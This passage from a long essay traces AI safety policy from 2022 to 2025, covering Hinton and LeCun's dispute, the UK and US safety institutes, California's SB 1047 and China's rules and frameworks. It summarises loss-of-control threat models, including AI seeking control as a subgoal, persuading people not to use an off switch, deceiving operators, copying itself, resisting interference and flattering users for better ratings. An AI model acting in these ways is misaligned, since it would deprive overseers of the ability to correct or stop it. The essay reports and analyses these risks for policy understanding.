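| November 2022 | Zhang speaks in Wuzhen; the CAC issues the final deep synthesis rules; OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
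| First half of 2023 | Chinese discussion of AI safety grows rapidly |

The timing makes it less likely that skepticism about language models led China to focus on content. The party was attacking recommendation algorithms in 2017, before BERT existed, and most of the prominent Chinese debate about what language models understand came after ChatGPT. Zhang shared the CAC's concern about deepfake fraud, but he gave his Wuzhen speech ten months after the draft rules. Gao and Huang's warning about general AI had no visible effect on either set of binding rules.

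The division of labor between agencies explains this better. The science ministry asked scholars for advice and got a principle about human control. The CAC already oversaw what people saw online, and it treated algorithms as a new way for information to spread. Older doubts about AI may have played some role, since Zhang had been criticizing neural networks for years and officials may have concluded that advanced AI was far off. But the party had wanted to control online information long before it had algorithms to regulate. It would have had the same reason to write these rules if every Chinese scientist had believed that machines could think.

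## 2023 and 2024 in the United Kingdom and the United States: Hinton's change of mind and the first safety institutes

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google and warned that the technology he had helped invent might escape human control. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In the year and a half after Hinton's announcement, he and Bengio urged governments to act on this danger, while LeCun told them it was imaginary. The United Kingdom and the United States each founded a safety institute during the same period.

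### Why Hinton changed his mind

Hinton had long thought that computer models were weaker than the human brain. In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, he said, "I have suddenly switched my views," and he now expected machines to become much more intelligent than people. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*, he recalled his shock when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny.

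He also had a technical argument about how machines learn from one another. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units affect each other. Suppose two computers run identical copies of a network in which one weight is 0.50. Training on chemistry papers would raise the weight by 0.04 in one copy, and training on court rulings would lower it by 0.02 in the other. If both copies instead apply the average of the two changes, the weight becomes 0.51 in each. Once they have done this for every weight, each copy has learned from both sets of texts. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) describes thousands of copies sharing what they learn in this way.

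People can't share knowledge by averaging their brains' connections, because no two brains are wired alike. A physicist has to put knowledge into words, and a student has to rebuild it slowly from them. In remarks that Fortune (2023) printed, Hinton compared copies of an AI model to 10,000 people who automatically know whatever one of them learns.

This helps to explain how a chatbot with about a trillion connections can hold far more facts than a person with about 100 trillion. It doesn't show that the chatbot can think with them. Hinton made a separate argument for that in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023). He accepted that chatbots only predict the next word, but said that nobody can do this really accurately without understanding the sentences. To demonstrate, he told OpenAI's GPT-4 that his rooms were white, blue or yellow,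 that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones alone.

A single riddle is weak evidence for Hinton's principle. The Othello network is better evidence because it built a model of the board just by learning to predict moves. But BERT had matched people on a reasoning test by picking up on words like "not", so fairly good predictions can also come from shortcuts. Hinton's argument gets stronger as the predictions improve and the test questions become less familiar.

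Hinton's reasoning from machine understanding to danger was close to Omohundro's. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* summarizes a talk that May in which Hinton predicted that developers would let systems set their own subgoals, and that the systems would find control a useful subgoal for almost any task. He told CBS that an off switch would not help much, because a system that had read Machiavelli and every novel could talk people out of using it. He also said that "because they understand, we need to think hard" about what happens next. This is the proposed mechanism in the opposite direction, since Hinton's belief in machine understanding led him to take loss of control more seriously. He still worried about misuse, including fake news and robot soldiers.

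### LeCun's answer

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, credited language models with some understanding. LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in September that they learn to represent the meaning of text as well as its style and syntax, and that their success had surprised him. But he thought they had little ability to reason. He pointed out that a child can easily learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, which no household robot could yet do.

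He thought the missing piece was a world model. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he defines this as a system that predicts how an imagined action would change the present state of the world. A machine with a world model can plan by predicting the results of different actions until it finds one that meets its goal. LeCun told TIME in January 2024 that language models could plan only things they had been trained on, so they were not a path to human-level intelligence. Omohundro's argument applies only to machines that can predict the effects of their actions, so LeCun's doubts, unlike Searle's, bear directly on loss of control.

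LeCun supported this with a calculation. Developers train a large language model on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at roughly two bytes each, for a total of 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes per second. The child has therefore taken in about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes, more than 50 times as much as the model. TIME's interviewer objected that text contains the history of human knowledge, while a toddler mostly sees simple facts about objects. LeCun replied that people never write down most of what they know.

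The calculation is less impressive than it looks. Successive moments of sight are nearly identical, so most of those bytes give the child no new information. Children born blind also learn how the world works.

LeCun also told TIME that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that people evolved that desire because they live in hierarchies. He said people would set the goals of AI systems, and smarter good systems would stop any bad one that somebody built. Pinker holds much the same view of dominance, and Russell's objection that control is useful for almost any task applies to both of them.

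Meta gave away its language models and had a commercial reason to resist rules that would make this harder, although LeCun had supported open research for years. He has not changed his mind about language models. In April 2026 he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks" and that language models were a dead end. By then he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, which had raised more than $1 billion to build world models. His 2024 claim about planning has become hard to defend for work done on a computer, though it remains more plausible for the physical world. He also said at Brown that systems that act without predicting the consequences might be dangerous, so like Zhang Bo, he sees some danger in AI's weaknesses.

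### One sentence about extinction

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. IT Brew (2023) counted more than 350 signers. They included Hinton, Bengio, Russell, Sutskever, several Chinese professors, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) pointed out that nobody from Meta's leadership had. The statement left open how AI might cause extinction and what governments should do about it, so people who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it alongside people who feared loss of control.

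Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any of the feared damage long before a rogue AI could. They also thought the company heads who had signed were asking for rules that would protect their own power. In their view, signers who believed that present systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centers. If the signers instead thought the danger still depended on a scientific breakthrough, governments should put present harms first.

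The second half of the dilemma has the same weakness as Etzioni's 2016 survey, because a distant danger may need years of preparation. The point about rogue humans is stronger because it doesn't depend on any view of machine understanding, and it gives even a government that takes extinction seriously a good reason to start with misuse.

Some of the criticism came from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Two of its members, Lajoie and Sridhar, objected to the focus on rogue superintelligence in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped to start Google's neural network research, titled a letter to his readers *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*. A few days later Ng and Hinton met to discuss their disagreement, and announced jointly that they both thought AI models understand the world. Ng still found the extinction scenarios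 implausible. He is a clear counterexample to the idea that doubts about loss of control come from doubts about understanding.

### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce in April 2023, before Hinton spoke out. The taskforce would work on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt for many uses. At first it was meant as much to build British capability as to study risks. On May 24 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) listed the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak assured the public that the government was looking at it very carefully. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a legal scholar, wrote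 on Inforrm that such claims seemed to have jolted the prime minister into action.

In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier he had published an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race to "God-like AI". He reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so someone openly worried about loss of control now had regular access to the top of government.

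On September 7 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name and its advisers. They included Bengio and Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI and then founded a research center to work on controlling advanced AI. Three more came from national security, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The other two were a senior doctor and Matt Clifford, an investor who was helping to organize the coming summit. The taskforce also partnered with the Center for AI Safety and with ARC Evals, which tested whether models could copy themselves and operate on their own. Yet Hogarth's examples of growing risk in this first report were cyberattacks and biological threats.

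Officials did not fully adopt Hinton's view. In an October discussion paper, excerpted in the post *UK Government publishes “Frontier AI”*, the government called catastrophic loss of control a "hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and said AI would first have to gain, or be given, control over something important, such as military or financial systems. On October 26 Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and mentioned the possibility of losing control of AI completely, but said people did not need to lose sleep over it.

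Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration, according to AISI. They named deliberate misuse and unintended control problems as causes of potentially catastrophic harm. They also agreed to support an international scientific review chaired by Bengio.

#### The institute's mandate

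The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) turned the taskforce into a permanent body whose mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Its early tests would cover four areas:

- abilities that could help criminals and other attackers, for example with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to democracy
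- the strength of the safeguards on AI systems
- loss of control.

The government described the last as the risk that the people in charge of an AI system would be "no longer capable of effectively constraining the system's behaviour". It expected this risk to grow as systems became more capable, autonomous and "goal-directed". The institute would test whether systems could "deceive human operators, autonomously replicate, or adapt to human attempts to intervene". It might also track whether people could use AI to build more powerful AI.

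Researchers can try to measure every ability and tendency on that list, and none depends on consciousness or on what counts as understanding. LeCun and Hinton could therefore have accepted the same tests while expecting different results. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in her foreword that the institute would move the discussion from the "speculative and philosophical" toward the empirical.

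The institute had money but little authority. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 annual funding for the rest of the decade, if the need remained. But the institute was not a regulator, depended on companies for access to their models, and would not declare any system safe. In May 2024 it published results for five leading language models. Some could solve simple software problems on their own, but none could plan and carry out longer tasks. These results agreed with LeCun's low opinion of the models' planning at the time, though they don't show what the models of 2026 can do.

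### Had a small circle captured the agenda?

Critics thought a few wealthy donors, company heads and like-minded researchers had persuaded governments to worry about science fiction. The criticism had some basis. The Center for AI Safety had organized the extinction statement in May and was advising the British taskforce by September. Both AI researchers on the taskforce's first advisory board were worried about loss of control, and no one on the board shared LeCun's views.

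Defenders replied that the most prominent signers did not need the donors' money, that Hinton had given up a senior job at Google, and that governments could work on more than one danger. The mandate supports the last point, because loss of control was only one of the four test areas. Security officials also outnumbered AI researchers on the advisory board by three to two, and Sunak had political reasons to hold the first summit on a subject where Britain could lead. The worried researchers got loss of control onto the agenda without displacing the other risks.

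In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee said that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and should pay more attention to economic opportunities and to near-term security and social risks (SCL, *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*, 2024). It also warned of "real and growing" regulatory capture, in which the biggest companies might shape the rules to suit themselves. *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report* (Antoniou, 2024) likewise summarized the committee's complaint as a disproportionate emphasis on safety.

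The House of Lords committee judged in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that threats to human existence were almost certain not to appear within three years and very unlikely to appear within ten, but it still wanted the government to keep watching for them. Its argument was about timing and what Britain would lose by falling behind, so it did not need to decide whether a language model understands anything.

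### How the interim scientific report handled the disagreement

Bengio's review had to satisfy people who disagreed about nearly all of this. Bengio and 74 other experts published interim findings in May as the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024). Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations had nominated the advisory panel.

The experts agreed that current systems were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of loss of control. They reported that researchers disagreed about future systems. Some found loss of control implausible, some found it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report did not average these opinions or give a probability. The experts explained that nobody had an accepted method for estimating one, and that scientists' opinions could not replace research.

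They treated the evidence with similar caution. Mathematical studies had found that many idealized agents that plan well would resist interference and gather resources. But most of these studies assumed that an agent's goal was random, and developers have considerable influence over their systems' goals. The experts also noted that systems sometimes reach their objectives in unintended ways. Chatbots, for example, can get better ratings by agreeing with users. More capable systems can find more such tricks, although better training had made some recent models easier to control. Even an irreversible loss of control might not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have spread beyond anyone's control for decades without bringing down the internet.

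Panel members could have their dissent printed at the end, but only Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland did, complaining that the tone was too negative and that the report neglected human rights assessments. Reporting disagreement in this way informs a minister honestly and avoids turning "very unlikely" into "impossible", but it also lets the minister choose whichever of the three positions is most convenient.

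### Washington hears everyone

American senators heard both sides of the same dispute. Russell and Bengio testified before a Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, described the central problem as keeping power forever over entities that will eventually be more powerful than people. LeCun gave his more reassuring testimony to the Intelligence Committee eight weeks later.

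Senator Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, then held nine closed "insight forums" between September and December on subjects including jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and national security. Bengio and Ng both took part in one on "doomsday scenarios". In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap that called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defense. They left the rules on risk largely to other committees, and Congress passed no general law on AI safety.

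President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, required companies to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order defined the models of concern by three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading "human control or oversight" through deception. Much of the rest of the order dealt with workers, consumers, privacy, and discrimination in areas such as housing and criminal justice.

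Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in London the day before her visit to Bletchley. The government placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has no power to punish companies. The UK and US institutes both kept their original names until 2025.

| Document | Misuse | Discrimination and other social harms | Loss of control |
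|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | Reports on models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks; screening of synthetic DNA orders | Separate sections on civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy | One of three examples of dangerous ability |
| US institute's launch announcement, November 2023 | Tests for dangerous abilities; ways to identify AI-generated content | Guidance on algorithmic discrimination | Not named |
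| UK institute's founding paper, November 2023 | One of four test areas, with weak safeguards as another | One of four test areas | One of four test areas |

Accusations that outside interests had captured AI policy were louder in Washington than in London. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was helping to pay the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile opinion piece, added that the RAND Corporation had heavily shaped the executive order and had taken $25 million from the same foundation. Two years later, David Sacks, President Donald Trump's AI adviser, was still making the accusation, arguing that "propaganda money" explained why only 39% of Americans, compared with 83% of Chinese,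 thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The foundation replied in Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on both the risks and the benefits. Sacks's comparison is weak evidence because the two countries differ in many ways besides who funds their think tanks.

The US institute's record is better evidence about influence. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2024, a fraction of what Britain was spending. In April it made Christiano, who was known for putting a high probability on disaster from advanced AI, its head of AI safety. But its first draft guidance for developers of powerful models, published that July, was about managing misuse. If Christiano's beliefs had determined the agenda, loss of control would presumably have come first.

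### California's SB 1047

The clearest test of the scientists' influence was SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024, and the Center for AI Safety's political arm was one of its sponsors. In its final form, the bill applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train, and to some expensive modified versions of them.

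Developers would have had to write and publish a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", and be able to shut down the models under their control. They would also have had to hire outside auditors from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The bill would have protected employees who reported dangers and let the state attorney general sue developers who broke the rules, with the largest penalties for violations that led to harm.

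The critical harms covered both misuse and loss of control, so legislators did not have to decide which was the greater danger. One was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage. A third was damage on the same scale by an AI system acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime.

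Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in an August letter to state leaders. They called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation, and complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more rules than AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. They argued that companies already claimed to be doing most of what the bill required.

The opponents gave different reasons. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection had helped start the boom in neural networks, wrote in Fortune that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models. She thought the shutdown rule would discourage companies from releasing models openly, which would hurt universities and small firms. That May, she had co-written an article in TIME arguing that language models are not sentient because they have no bodies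 and so no feelings, but her case against the bill did not rely on this. She was also running her own new AI company.

Ng compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He wanted the state to regulate dangerous uses rather than the motor itself. LeCun was the only one of the three who relied heavily on a deflationary claim. He dismissed the fear of extinction that motivated the bill as an illusion spread by a few think tanks. He also predicted that rules on research and development would devastate the industry.

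Some of Li's criticism was overstated by August, because Wiener had already amended the bill so that developers no longer had to be able to shut down copies outside their control. But her concern about liability was reasonable. A company that releases a model openly cannot monitor what others do with it, and its lawyers might have forbidden the release because of a vague duty of "reasonable care".

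The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In his veto message he wrote that a law based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model in a risky setting or for important decisions, which is close to Ng's argument about the motor. Unlike LeCun, who thought the danger was an illusion, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems could do.

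Newsom had other reasons to be cautious. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. He had also worried publicly about its effect on an industry vital to the state. The same month, he signed bills on deepfakes and on labels for AI-generated content, which had far less powerful opponents. On the day of the veto, he announced that Li would help the state develop new safeguards, together with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court.

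## China, 2023 to 2025: skeptical scientists, content rules and the first official warnings about losing control

On July 13, 2023, China published rules for chatbots and other generative AI that dealt mainly with the content these systems could produce. Five days later, the Chinese computer scientist Zeng Yi told the United Nations Security Council that these systems had no real understanding, but that AI might still cause human extinction. Over the next two years, Chinese officials also began to warn about losing control of AI, mostly in non-binding documents.

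### Five scientists and what they doubted

Zhu Songchun directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and sits on a national body that advises the party and the government. He makes the third deflationary claim, that present methods will not reach general AI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him comparing the progress of Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. He says these models are uninterpretable, may leak data, and lack causal and mathematical reasoning, though later progress in mathematics has weakened that last criticism.

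Zhu wants a general AI to handle an unlimited range of tasks, including ones nobody defined in advance. He also wants it to set its own tasks and act on values instead of just following patterns in data. He thinks this would make it safer, because people trust each other when they share values. His institute's test for general AI therefore scores a system's values as well as its vision, language and movement. But a machine that sets its own tasks has something close to goals of its own, so Zhu's success would remove one of the usual reasons for thinking that people cannot lose control of AI.

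Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu who founded an institute for applied AI at Tsinghua University, has narrower doubts. He says that language models waste computing power, divide text into pieces clumsily, and cannot "truly understand the physical world". He would combine them with models of physical laws. His view is a limited version of the first claim, that AI has no understanding, and it resembles LeCun's complaint about missing world models. Unlike LeCun, Zhang takes extreme risks seriously. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, records that in September 2024 he signed a statement in Venice with Yoshua Bengio and others that called for joint action against potentially catastrophic risks.

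Zeng, who led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, builds networks that imitate the brain's electrical pulses. He told the Security Council that current AI only seems intelligent and is "without real understanding", so nobody should trust it as a responsible agent. He saw a near-term risk of extinction because people had not found a way to stop AI from exploiting human weaknesses. In the long term, he said, nobody had given a superintelligence any practical reason to protect humans. Zeng also holds a version of the third claim, since he believes only a machine that copies the brain's structure and evolution can be truly intelligent.

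Unlike Hinton, who worries about AI because he thinks it understands, Zeng worries partly because he thinks it doesn't. A system that doesn't understand death may do something lethal without hesitation, especially if people have trusted it with an important decision. This is a reason to fear machines that people misjudge, but it barely addresses whether such machines would evade attempts to stop them. Zeng's long-term warning covers that danger, but only for future systems that he thinks engineers will have to build differently.

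Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, China's only Turing Award winner, makes none of the four claims in his warnings. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) quotes a speech he gave in Shanghai in July 2024. He said people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and it would eliminate them if they did nothing. In 2025 he cited deceptive behavior by language models as evidence of an existential risk. Yao has excellent access to the leadership, and Xi Jinping sent him a public letter of praise in 2024.

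In 2024 Zhou Bowen, who directs the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed the "AI 45° law." On a graph with ability on one axis and safety on the other, a system that improves equally in both moves along a line at 45 degrees. Zhou thought real systems were far below that line because developers had invested much more in ability than in safety. His argument depends on AI continuing to improve quickly, so it is nearly the opposite of a deflationary view.

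| Scientist | Deflationary claim | Stated view of extreme risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu Songchun | Present methods will not reach general AI | Safety requires building values into the machine |
| Zhang Yaqin | Language models do not understand the physical world | Countries should act jointly against catastrophic risks |
| Zeng Yi | Current AI has no real understanding; general AI needs a brainlike design | AI could cause extinction soon or later |
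| Andrew Yao | None | Powerful AI will eliminate people unless they act |
| Zhou Bowen | None | Safety is falling behind ability |

Zeng and Zhang have both put their names to warnings about catastrophe, though they should be the least worried of the five if doubts about understanding led scientists to ignore loss of control. Zhu fits that hypothesis best, but he has tied his doubts about language models to a rival program that he leads and that needs funding.

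### How common was the skepticism?

Hannas and colleagues work with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They wanted to know whether Chinese scientists doubted that language models would lead to general AI. They first collected public statements by senior scientists and officials, then checked whether the scientists' research matched what they said.

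For the second part, Hannas and colleagues searched a large database for papers since 2021 with mainly Chinese authors that mentioned both general AI and language models. They found about 35 papers, and a web search added 43. The lead analyst removed 15 of the 78 as off topic. Another team member read the remaining 63 and picked 24 as examples of research on weaknesses that keep language models from becoming general. The team concluded that "major elements" of China's AI community doubted that larger language models would be enough for general AI and were considering other routes.

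The study is good evidence that prominent skeptics exist, but it cannot show how many there are, because Hannas and colleagues chose the statements and the 24 papers as examples and did not count scientists who disagreed. They name Zhu as an author of six of those papers. Several of the others are about improving language models, for example by adapting them efficiently to new tasks, and a researcher who works on a weakness does not necessarily think the whole approach will fail.

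The scientists they quote also differ. Tang Jie, who founded the language model company Zhipu, thinks AI needs contact with the physical world, but also that larger models still have a long way to go. Huang Tiejun, who had warned about general AI in 2021, expects larger models to keep improving and wants to add live information from the senses. Heung-Yeung Shum, a former Microsoft executive, agrees with the view that ChatGPT's technology will never produce real intelligence.

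These doubts did reach research policy. In May 2023 the Beijing city government published a plan with five items on general AI technology. Four were about language models, and the fifth called for "new paths", including robots that learn from their surroundings and systems modeled on the brain. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said China should pursue general AI in several ways.

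The third claim therefore seems to have encouraged officials to look for additional routes to general AI. A government looking for such routes presumably thinks general AI is possible, and it has no obvious reason to dismiss the dangers. Hannas and colleagues did not ask the scientists how they ranked the risks, so their study cannot show that skepticism shifted attention from loss of control to other problems.

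### What a company has to test

The CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023. The rules took effect on August 15 and bind companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Laboratories that do not offer a public service are exempt, even if they develop very capable models.

Providers must uphold "core socialist values". They may not generate material that calls for overthrowing the state, damages the country's image, or promotes separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred. The measures also prohibit violent, obscene and false content, and require companies to prevent discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property. Services that could sway the public also need a security assessment and a registered algorithm, as under the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms.

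An April draft had been stricter, requiring generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model could guarantee. The final version calls for companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, but it keeps the political prohibitions. Singer and his co-authors connect the general softening to the party's wish to revive the economy after the COVID-19 lockdowns.

In February 2024 TC260, the standards committee, published a document on how companies should carry out the assessment. The procedure has four main steps.

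1. The company checks its training data. It must not collect from a source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, and people must inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items. At least 96% of these must be acceptable.
2. It writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, and tries at least 1,000 of them on the model. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
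3. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of those it receives.
4. It writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those it receives.

The last step prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything. It also covers sensitive subjects, including China's political system, history and national heroes, so a chatbot cannot simply avoid them.

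TC260 set a minimum number of test questions for each risk, which gives a rough measure of its priorities.

| Category | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copying protected work | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
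| Wrong or unreliable answers in specialized services | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | | 1,130 |

The first category accounts for about a quarter of the risks and 35% of these minimums. Companies can distribute the other 870 questions as they like. The category also includes obscenity and terrorism, so not all of it is narrowly political. But TC260 also gave political content extra weight in its keyword rules, which require companies to keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first category and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

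Loss of control is not among the 31 risks. A draft from October 2023 included an instruction to companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but no test for any of this. The procedure would also be a poor model for such a test, because a 10% failure rate may be tolerable for offensive text but not for shutting down when ordered to.

The standard was not a law, but companies had good reason to follow it because regulators used it when deciding whether to register a service. A revised version became a national standard and took effect in November 2025. Both the measures and the standard extended the CAC's existing content rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, so they can be explained without scientists' doubts about machine understanding.

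### Loss of control enters official texts

Between July 2024 and September 2025, Chinese leaders and government bodies wrote about AI safety in increasingly specific terms.

| Date | Text or event | Who was responsible | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | The party's Central Committee; Xi led the drafting | Officials, as party policy |
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | TC260 | Nobody |
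| February 2025 | CnAISDA's founding initiative | A network of universities and institutes | Nobody |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Zheng Nanning gave the briefing; Xi set out the policy | Officials, as political guidance |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency center, with outside experts | Nobody |

At the Third Plenum, the Central Committee set economic and social policy for the following years. Its decision called for an AI safety supervision system, in a passage on public safety that also covered cybersecurity. The committee did not say which dangers of AI it meant. An official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu Province interpreted the decision more broadly in the party's newspaper and asked for research on how to control large general-purpose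 models.

Two months later TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework. *AI Safety Governance Framework*, a summary by the consultancy Asia Growth Partners, lists flaws inside AI systems, such as bias and poor interpretability, as well as risks from their use in networks, the physical world, people's thinking and ethics. The ethical risks include the possibility that AI could acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from people. This made loss of control an official risk category, but TC260 gave companies no way to measure it.

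#### A safety institute without a laboratory

At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese scientists spoke in favor of creating a counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and some set up websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In February 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) debuted at an event connected with the AI summit in Paris.

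CnAISDA brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Its leading figures include Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan, the policy scholar who led the drafting of the 2021 ethical norms. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, presented CnAISDA to foreigners as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said it had government support. Singer and colleagues could not establish its exact relationship to the state.

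Its founding initiative called for scientific agreement on dangers that nobody should allow and for early warnings of AI that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". By contrast, when France and India announced new institutes in January 2025, neither government mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control.

But CnAISDA did not test models, and in mid-2025 it appeared to have no budget or staff of its own. The British institute had started with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 employees. Some CnAISDA members did test models, but they had already been doing so before they joined. Singer and colleagues think the government supported the network mainly to take part in international discussions. The founders could still use their new position to influence policy at home, and the Politburo's next discussion of AI gave them some reason for hope.

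#### Zheng Nanning briefs the Politburo

On April 25, 2025, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. Gao Wen had addressed the first, in 2018. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, gave the lecture at the second. Xi told the meeting that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities, and called for systems to monitor the technology, warn of dangers and respond to emergencies.

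In a 2017 paper, Zheng and his colleagues argued that machines could never completely replace people, however intelligent they became, because human life is too uncertain and its problems too open-ended. They recommended systems that keep human judgment involved. This view is skeptical about what machines can do alone, but it also gives Zheng a reason to want people to stay in charge. He has since publicly warned about losing control of AI.

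The party published a summary of Xi's remarks but not of Zheng's arguments, so outsiders cannot tell whether Zheng persuaded the leaders of anything or whether officials had chosen him to explain a policy they already favored. Still, a scientist with limited expectations of machines was present when leaders called for stronger precautions.

#### Framework 2.0

TC260 and the computer emergency center published the second framework on September 15, 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that the CAC guided the project and that the framework's acknowledgments name leading laboratories, universities and companies, including Alibaba and Huawei. Experts therefore had a clear way to influence an official text, although the acknowledgments do not show who wrote which passage.

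The drafters gave much more space to extreme risks than they had a year earlier. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes their warning that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, become self-aware and end up "vying with humanity for control". They also worried that terrorists could use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive material about such weapons out of the training data.

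A new appendix puts human control first among the principles for trustworthy AI. It calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages and for developers to provide circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These precautions are sensible against an ordinary malfunction but would be less reliable against a capable machine with a fixed goal, as Russell had warned.

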